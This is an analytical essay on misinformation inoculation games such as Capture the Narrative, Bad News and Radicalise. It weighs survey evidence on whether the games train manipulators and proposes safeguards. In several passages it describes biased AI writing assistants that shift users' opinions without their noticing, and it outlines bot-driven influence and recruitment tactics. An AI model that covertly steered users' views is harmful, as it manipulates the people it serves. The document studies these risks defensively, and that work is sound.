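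UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025) reports that a team from Queensland University of Technology was fourth on points after the four weeks but won the final, in which human judges assessed the top four teams' presentations. In the last week, the team had studied undecided voters, concluded that they wanted credible evidence, and tried to reduce their scepticism about Hawthorne. The judges preferred this approach to the strategies that had scored more points.

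Hawthorne won the election with 51.28 percent of the vote. When Pearce ran the simulation again without the players' bots, Castillo won with 50.5 percent. He concluded that the bots had swung the election.

The bots may have caused the 1.8-point difference between the two runs, but the evidence is weak, because chance affects how citizens change their minds. If all 4,000 citizens had voted by tossing a coin, two runs would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The coin-toss comparison is rough, since citizens had political leanings, which would make results vary less, and influenced one another, which could make them vary more. Repeating each version many times would show whether the bots had an effect. The difference is also a poor measure of what one side's bots could achieve unopposed, because both candidates had bots working for them. Three of the four top-scoring teams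 had backed Castillo, who lost.

### What students said before and after

The organisers surveyed 256 students before the contest and 83 after it. They matched the answers of students who completed both and tested for changes with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other.

Students rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a higher number means less agreement. The table gives median ratings, with a range where an entry covers several statements.

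| Subject of the statements | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Bots influence public opinion | 1 | 1 |
| Concern about bots, and how common their posts are | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence in detecting bots | 3 | 3 |
| Willingness to create or spread various kinds of content | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Guilt, regret, shame and anxiety about spreading misinformation, and the need to correct it | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |

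The typical student remained neutral about their ability to detect bots. The organisers regard this as contrary to inoculation theory. But McGuire's theory is about resisting an attack, and in his own experiment the students who were most certain beforehand resisted poorly. The survey also measured only students' confidence. It did not test whether they could tell bot accounts from human ones, so they might have become better or worse at it without knowing.

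Students were also asked whether they could tell the organisers' citizens from other teams' bots. Of the 69 who answered, 40 percent thought they could, 27 percent thought they could not, and 32 percent were neutral. The organisers describe 59 percent as "unable to distinguish" the two, but that figure includes the neutral students. Language models ran both kinds of account, so the answers are weak evidence of whether students could pick out a bot among people.

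Mackey-Laws reports that some teams identified the simulated citizens with up to 85 percent accuracy and wrote posts to sway them individually. It is unclear how the teams measured this, but it is another reason not to treat a confidence rating as a test of skill.

Kaito Ozawa, a member of the winning team, told UNSW that the contest had been "an eye opener" and had made him more careful on social media. Others may have had the same experience, but the survey showed no general rise in concern about bots. Students were already concerned when they signed up, which left less room for an increase.

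### Whether the contest dulled students' scruples

Before the contest, students were fairly comfortable posting content that matched their own views. They were reluctant to spread what they believed was misinformation, and most reluctant to build or run bots that did so on an employer's instructions (an average of 3.79, where 5 means strongly disagree). These positions did not change significantly.

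The students' feelings about spreading misinformation changed after the contest. Beforehand, their answers to the statement about guilt averaged 1.72, close to strong agreement, and their answers about regret and wanting to correct misinformation were almost the same. Afterwards, the median answers to the statements about feelings were neutral or mild disagreement. The organisers infer that a competitive setting with few consequences can wear down people's emotional resistance to spreading misinformation, even when their stated ethics stay the same.

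Chance does not plausibly explain the change, since the p-values for these statements range from about one in a million to one in 77,000. The organisers do not give the number of matched pairs, but p-values this low require roughly 20 or more students to have changed their answers, nearly all in the same direction.

It is unclear whether the contest caused the change, because no control group of students answered both surveys without taking part. People may give the more respectable answer the first time they see a question about guilt, and a less careful one a month later. It would be surprising if that alone moved the typical answer from agreement to neutrality, but nobody measured its effect.

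About two thirds of the students who answered the first survey did not answer the second. The organisers compared each student's answers with that student's own earlier ones, so a different mix of students cannot by itself explain the change. But the result may not extend to the students who left, who may have been more likely to feel bad about the task. If feelings moved by an average of 1.5 points among the 83 who stayed and not at all among the other 173, the average change for the whole group would be about half a point. The organisers found no detectable difference in technical skill between those who finished and those who did not (p = 0.407), but the two groups may still have differed in their scruples.

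The students were also an unusual group. Most came from technical fields, 89 percent had experience with the programming language Python, and all had signed up for a contest in manipulation.

The most serious doubt is that the second set of answers may have been about something different from the first. Before the contest, a student asked about guilt over building bots to spread misinformation had to imagine doing it, presumably to real people. A month later, the same student had spent weeks doing it to 4,000 pieces of software, with the organisers' encouragement. A student who still objected to deceiving real people could reasonably answer "I don't feel guilty." The organisers have not published the exact wording of these statements, so it is hard to know how students understood them.

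This would also explain why stated ethics stayed the same. Questions about an employer's instructions are about real life, so students had no reason to answer them differently after playing a game. They could more easily read questions about feelings as being about the past month. It would also explain why they were less keen to correct misinformation, if they were thinking of falsehoods about Hawthorne and Castillo, which would mislead nobody outside the game.

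But the organisers' reading could still be right. Someone who has spent a month treating manipulation as an engineering problem might feel less uneasy about a real chance to manipulate people, whatever they think of it in principle. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. A better survey would ask separate questions about the simulation and real accounts, repeat them some months later, and put the same questions to students randomly assigned to wait for a later round. If students' guilt fell only about the simulation, there would be little to worry about.

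### A defensive phase, debriefs and new scoring

The organisers concede that students learned to manipulate without being trained to detect manipulation by others. McGuire's students read rebuttals, but students in the contest got an equivalent only when a rival team happened to supply one. In future rounds, the organisers want to reward teams for identifying and neutralising rivals' bots during the contest.

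The detection half of such a contest has a precedent. In early 2015 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a four-week competition to find bots that were promoting a view about vaccination on Twitter. According to *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (2016), competitors had to separate these from other kinds of bots, and from bots trying to influence other discussions. The competition was meant to test detection methods, not to teach people to resist persuasion. Students in a defensive phase of Capture the Narrative could likewise write good detection software without getting better at reading a post critically.

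Such a phase would also need posts by real people to be useful outside the game, because almost every account on Legit Social was a bot. Teams would have to lose points for false accusations, since otherwise they could do well by accusing everyone.

The organisers also recommend structured weekly debriefs. These could supply the missing refutation if students had to explain how a rival's campaign misled citizens and how to answer it. Students could also use the debriefs to discuss what the same tactics would do to real people.

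Their third change would give teams more points for changes of opinion that last and fewer for each additional post. If points grew with the square root of the number of posts, for instance, a team that posted 100 times as much would earn only 10 times as many points. This would discourage spam, but rewarding lasting persuasion would also make the contest better practice for manipulators. The defensive phase and the debriefs would therefore matter more than under the old scoring.

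The organisers would also like to pair technical students with non-technical ones. Half of those surveyed afterwards agreed that building a bot was easy, but students with no Python experience found it harder.

### Later rounds

School versions already use some of these ideas. The first, Win the Farm, launched in October 2025 for pupils in Years 7 to 10, aged roughly 12 to 16. According to UNSW (2025), the game begins just after the pig Snowball's exile in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and pupils support either his rival Napoleon or a hen called Hetty in an election. They choose a bot's personality, subjects and tactics, and their teachers give a media literacy lesson alongside the game. Google Cloud, which supplied the technology, reports that the bots produced more than 120,000 posts and that a filter checked each one for harmful content before pupils saw it.

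Day of AI Australia's *On the Fence*, scheduled for 2 to 13 November 2026, uses Capture the Narrative's technology for a contest about health information. In the story, the animals of Coolabah Creek vote on whether to switch to a product called EmuLabs SuperHealth or keep their higher-quality feed. Each team can have only three bots. Pupils may enter only after their teacher has taught a lesson on health and AI, so instruction is no longer left out. But bots still score points through activity, so teams may still feel pressure to post more.

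UNSW also planned to run the university contest again in 2026 with a new story. As of early December 2026, no surveys from a second university round or from either school version appear to be public.

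## Whether the games train manipulators

The fall in guilt among the students in Capture the Narrative raises an old worry that such games train manipulators. When *Bad News* was released in English in 2018, a Gizmodo reporter called it "a blueprint for misguiding people online". In *Spreading Learning through Fake News Games*, Schrier (2021) describes teaching university students with three games that cast them as the villain, and asks whether such games could train more bad actors.

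The worry that these games train manipulators combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Players might get better at manipulating people, become more willing to do it, or leave the game with tools they didn't have before. They might also come to believe what they wrote, even though the game is meant to protect them from persuasion.

Researchers have done little to measure directly whether the games train manipulators. Abed and colleagues reviewed 54 games and summarised what studies of them had tested, such as whether players could tell true content from false, what they would share, how much they thought they had learned and whether they enjoyed playing. Their summary includes neither skill at manipulation nor the intention to deceive.

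### Skill

*Radicalise*, the game about extremist recruiters, produced the clearest gain in a skill that a manipulator could use. The player is Chief Recruitment Officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, a fictional group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. Over four levels, the player finds a vulnerable person on social media, gains their trust, isolates them from the people around them and pressures them into committing a crime for the group.

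Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, randomly assigned 291 people in Britain to play *Radicalise* or *Tetris*. Participants then rated how vulnerable the people in ten invented profiles were to recruitment. *Radicalise* players rated the eight vulnerable people 5.11 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.28 for *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of the two people who were not especially vulnerable, so *Radicalise* had apparently not led players to rate everyone as more vulnerable.

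A teacher could use this skill to notice a teenager who needs help, and a recruiter could use it to choose a target. The paper does not discuss the second use. However, choosing a target is a small part of recruiting someone, and the trial did not test whether players became better at winning a stranger's trust.

There is little evidence on whether these games make players more persuasive. Players of *Breaking the News* rated their own ability to produce influential media slightly higher afterwards, and elite debaters coached by an AI improved slightly, but both results could be due to chance. Games in which players pick from prewritten posts probably teach little about writing, and a game with an AI co-writer may not teach much more. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research in which people who wrote with AI assistants took mental shortcuts that undermined what they would normally learn from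 writing. But players of such a game would also need less skill to do harm, because they could use a similar assistant outside the game.

Security courses raise the same question when students write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Successful phishing is easy to count, and many organisations already send their staff harmless fake phishing emails and record who clicks. A course could send out messages that students wrote before and after training, along with messages by students still waiting to take the course. If only the trained students' messages drew more clicks, the course would have made them better attackers. Sending the students fake phishing emails would show whether the practice also protected them.

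A trial of an inoculation game could use this design. Each player would write one persuasive post before the game and another after it. Readers who didn't know which post was written first would rate their own opinions before and after reading. A control group would follow the same procedure but play *Tetris* instead.

### Willingness to deceive

Several trials have asked players what they would share, and the results are mildly reassuring. *Breaking Harmony Square* reports that *Harmony Square* players became less likely to say they would share manipulative posts. Business Insider puts the fall at 11 percent. *How to “inoculate” against multimodal misinformation* reports that *Cat Park* players were also less willing to share misinformation than a control group.

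The *Bad Vaxx* trials are more informative because they varied the player's role. Across the three trials, Appel and colleagues found that people who had played the defender were 0.13 standard deviations less willing to share manipulative posts than the control group, while people who had played the manipulator did not differ reliably from it. In the largest trial, the manipulator players' willingness was 0.08 points higher than the control group's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

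Few participants wanted to share manipulative posts in the first place, so a game could have raised their willingness much more than it could have lowered it. The trials found no clear rise.

But people who share a misleading post often believe it, so sharing one is not the same as setting out to deceive. A player could learn to spot manipulative posts and refuse to pass them on to friends, yet still write one for a paying client.

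The surveys in Capture the Narrative came closer to measuring willingness to deceive, which did not clearly change even though students' guilt weakened. An informal classroom report also suggests that players may feel little discomfort. In *(86) Unease*, Hansen-Staszyński (2025), a teacher, describes asking adolescents to note any moments when *Bad News* made them uneasy. He lists eleven answers, and only one is an objection to a technique, the use of fear and anger. Others were that nothing was uncomfortable or that the choices were unrealistic. He suspects that growing up online had already desensitised his students, in which case the game revealed their attitude rather than causing it, but he had no earlier answers to compare these with.

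Saleh and colleagues give an ethical reason for casting the player as the recruiter in *Radicalise*. They designed the game for people whom extremists might target, and such people may resent a lesson that treats them as potential victims. Playing the recruiter avoids labelling them as vulnerable, while showing them how someone might approach them and letting them feel powerful.

This treats the audience considerately, but the feeling of power could cause trouble. The same paper lists a search for personal significance among the motives that draw people to extremism, and a role with the power to manipulate and blackmail others might appeal to the same wish. The absurd cause makes it unlikely that anyone would want to join the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, but players at risk of recruitment might still find the recruiter's work attractive. The trial could not show whether they would, because its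 participants came from an ordinary online survey panel and nobody asked them about willingness to recruit.

### Tools and the designers' reply

Sander van der Linden answered the objection on the day *Bad News* came out. He told Gizmodo that professionals "already know how to do it", and that the game did not give other people their financial or political motives for spreading fake news. He thought the game would be "a small risk worth taking" if it educated millions of people. PC Gamer's *Bad News browser game aims to help players identify fake news* quotes him making a similar point to the BBC, that real people are already using these techniques. The designers also describe the doses as "severely weakened" on the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Bad News Game* page.

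Most of this is convincing for *Bad News* itself. Players choose from prepared options and learn six techniques that anyone could read about in a newspaper. The game doesn't give them any software or accounts to use afterward.

The point about weak doses is less convincing than it sounds. In McGuire's theory, a weakened attack is one that fails to persuade its recipient, but that doesn't limit what it teaches someone who wants to attack others. A hoax about *SpongeBob SquarePants* is unlikely to mislead the player, but it demonstrates impersonation about as well as a serious hoax would.

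The reply is even weaker when players get working bots and live feedback. Teams in Capture the Narrative got bots, a Python template for controlling them, and a leaderboard. According to *On Capturing the Narrative*, 75 percent of students had never used a social media platform's official programming interface, and 88 percent had never used an unofficial one. Instructions for using these interfaces are public, but students learn more from four weeks of practice than from reading instructions. The feedback matters most, because a leaderboard gives players at least a rough idea of which of yesterday's posts worked, which they can't learn from a published list of techniques.

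Even so, the contest probably did little to widen access to tools. The template was for a platform that the organisers had built, so a student would have to adapt it for a real one. Real platforms also try to detect bots and suspend their accounts. Schrier's students complained that nothing like this happened in the games they played. A student who wants a bot can also now ask a coding assistant to write one. The contest mainly gives such a student experience in running bots and adjusting a campaign.

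Van der Linden's point about motives applies better to the more realistic games than his point about public techniques. A student who has bots, practice and feedback still needs a reason to manipulate real people. The case for these games therefore depends on how willing players are to do so, which researchers have hardly measured.

### Coming to believe what one writes

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that arguing for a position can change the speaker's own mind. In a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, students gave a talk in favour of an assigned opinion while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further than the listeners'.

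Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, found that people may not even have to make the argument. He told 50 psychology students that they would write essays in favour of either a general or a specialised college education, and they knew that the choice of side was arbitrary. They judged ten arguments on the subject and then gave their opinions on a scale from 0 (for general education) to 20 (for specialised), but they never wrote the essays.

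| Original view | Told to argue for general education | Told to argue for specialised education |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured general education | 6.87 | 10.15 |
| Favoured specialised education | 13.10 | 14.08 |

Students' opinions were closer to the side they expected to defend. Greenwald attributes this to students being fairer to the other side when they expected to defend it. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected arguments against it, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments for it as against it.

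He lists other possible reasons why role-play persuades people. They may look only for arguments that support their assigned position, trust arguments more when they think they came up with them, or build a case that happens to suit their own way of thinking. Greenwald warns that the evidence for the effect is not clear-cut. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, notes that theories of attitude change make conflicting predictions about how an issue's importance affects whether role-play works better than just receiving the arguments.

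AI writing assistants seem to produce a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023). The article quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that writing this way "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

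*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, whose assistant offered biased completions as they typed. Most were unaware of the bias, as a 2024 version of the paper had also reported. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than reading prewritten arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the change.

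A game with an AI co-writer could work similarly. Suppose the player has to turn readers against a new vaccine. The model drafts several arguments, and the player keeps the ones that sound most convincing, which are likely to be the ones that would convince the player. After some editing, the post may feel like the player's own work.

Players know that their job is to mislead, whereas people using a biased assistant think they are expressing their own views. That difference should protect players, but Greenwald's students knew that their side was arbitrary, and their opinions still moved. The quality of the arguments probably matters more. Greenwald chose a question with reasonable arguments on both sides, while a player who writes an obvious lie has no reason to believe it. A capable model will often suggest something in between, such as true but carefully selected facts, and the player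 may not know how to rebut them. The risk should therefore be greatest in a realistic game about a real, disputed subject.

The *Bad Vaxx* trials offer some indirect evidence that playing a manipulator does not lead people to believe misleading claims. People who had played that role rated misleading vaccine posts as more manipulative than the control group did. However, someone can call a post manipulative and still believe its claim. The players also worked for cartoonish villains and had no AI to write for them.

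A debrief could help, but the results on warnings suggest that it has to do more than tell players the material was biased. It could give them the missing counterarguments, as McGuire's refutations did. Better still, players could write the rebuttal themselves, so that their tendency to believe their own arguments would favour the truth. The game could also tell players at the start that they will have to switch sides, since Greenwald's results suggest that people weigh arguments more evenly when they expect to defend a view they don't hold. Nobody seems to have tested either idea in a game with an AI co-writer.

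### When the benefit outweighs the harm

Van der Linden's phrase "a small risk worth taking" implies a calculation. A game does more good than harm if

b > q · h

Here b is the average protection per player, q is the share of players who turn to manipulation because of the game, and h is the harm that each of them does. b and h must be measured in the same unit, such as the number of times someone is misled. q excludes people who would have become manipulators anyway.

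All the numbers in this table are invented. In the first row, the game prevents one case of someone being misled for every 20 players, so b is 0.05. One player in 10,000 becomes a manipulator and misleads 200 people.

| Invented case | b | q | h | q · h | Net benefit per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators work by hand | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Manipulators use AI | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
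| The same, but the game protects twice as well | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| The same as the second case, but far fewer players turn | 0.05 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Appel and colleagues estimate that *Bad News* reached about a million people in its first two years. With a million players, the game in the first row would prevent 50,000 cases and create 100 manipulators, who would mislead 20,000 people. If AI let each manipulator reach ten times as many people, they would mislead 200,000, and the game would do more harm than good.

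The tenfold increase is hypothetical, but AI clearly raises h. *On Capturing the Narrative* argues that a few people with ordinary consumer equipment can now run influence operations that used to require the resources of a state. Chatbots are also more persuasive than professional canvassers, so a new manipulator no longer needs much talent. AI may raise b too, because people who meet more manipulation have more to gain from protection. But they gain only if the game protects them against the kind of manipulation they meet, and there is little evidence that it protects them against persuasive chatbots. The benefit may also fade within weeks, while a new manipulator could carry on for years.

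The formula leaves out players who were already manipulating people and become better at it. Adding them gives

b > q · h + s · g

where s is the share of such players and g is the extra harm that each does because of the game. Van der Linden's reply amounts to saying that g is close to zero for professionals and q is close to zero for everyone else. The first part is plausible, and AI may make it more so, since a manipulator with a good model has less to learn from a game.

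The second part is almost impossible to check in an ordinary trial. If researchers followed 1,500 players and none became a manipulator, the true share could still be as high as about 1 in 500. At that share, the invented figures for manipulators who work by hand give q · h = 0.4, eight times the benefit. Trials can measure b reasonably well but provide little evidence about a harm this rare. Designers therefore have good reason to include safeguards that are easy to add, without waiting for proof that the harm exists.

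### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Which worry it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional setting | Coming to believe what one writes | The techniques still work on real subjects |
| No tools that players can take away | Access to tools | Players keep what they learned from practice |
| A turn as the defender | Willingness, and belief if players write rebuttals | Does not remove any skill at manipulation |
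| Debrief | Belief and willingness | A simple warning about bias may not work |
| Scores that do not reward deception alone | Willingness | Players may still learn which deceptions work |

Fictional settings are already common. Abed and colleagues found made-up misinformation in 42 of the 54 games. *Troll Factory*, one of the games Schrier used, instead has players choose among real social media posts, including hateful ones about immigrants. About half of her students felt they learned more from it than from the cartoon world of *Harmony Square*, and the other half felt the opposite. Fiction may therefore be less engaging for some players. A game with an AI co-writer has a stronger reason to use fiction anyway, because the model can produce good arguments about real subjects but has much less information to draw on for an invented one.

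Organisers can easily keep tools inside the game when players only write posts. If players run bots, organisers can keep the code on their own servers. Players can then set a bot's personality and tactics through a menu, as they do in the school version of Capture the Narrative, though university computing students would lose some useful programming practice. Organisers should also keep any simulated audience that scores drafts inside the game, since a manipulator could use it to test messages before posting them.

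The evidence is best for giving players a turn as the defender, though it is limited. In the *Bad Vaxx* trials, only the defenders became less willing to share manipulative posts, and they learned to recognise the techniques as well as the manipulators did. Each player had only one role, so the trials don't show what happens when someone plays both. In six of the games that Abed and colleagues reviewed, including *FakeYou*, players already do both, competing by creating misinformation and detecting each other's.

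Scoring may be the most neglected safeguard against training manipulators. The Gizmodo reporter's first attempt at *Bad News* ended early, after the reporter admitted feeling uncomfortable about a hoax that a meteorite would hit the West Coast. The game thus penalized the reporter for having a scruple. A designer could let reluctant players continue in another role, perhaps as someone who exposes the campaign from inside.

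Schrier's students similarly complained that their following grew at least a little whatever they chose. A game could deduct points when simulated readers come to harm, or when another player exposes the deception and explains it to the audience. The manipulating player would then have to think about how people detect such tricks, which targets of manipulation also need to know.
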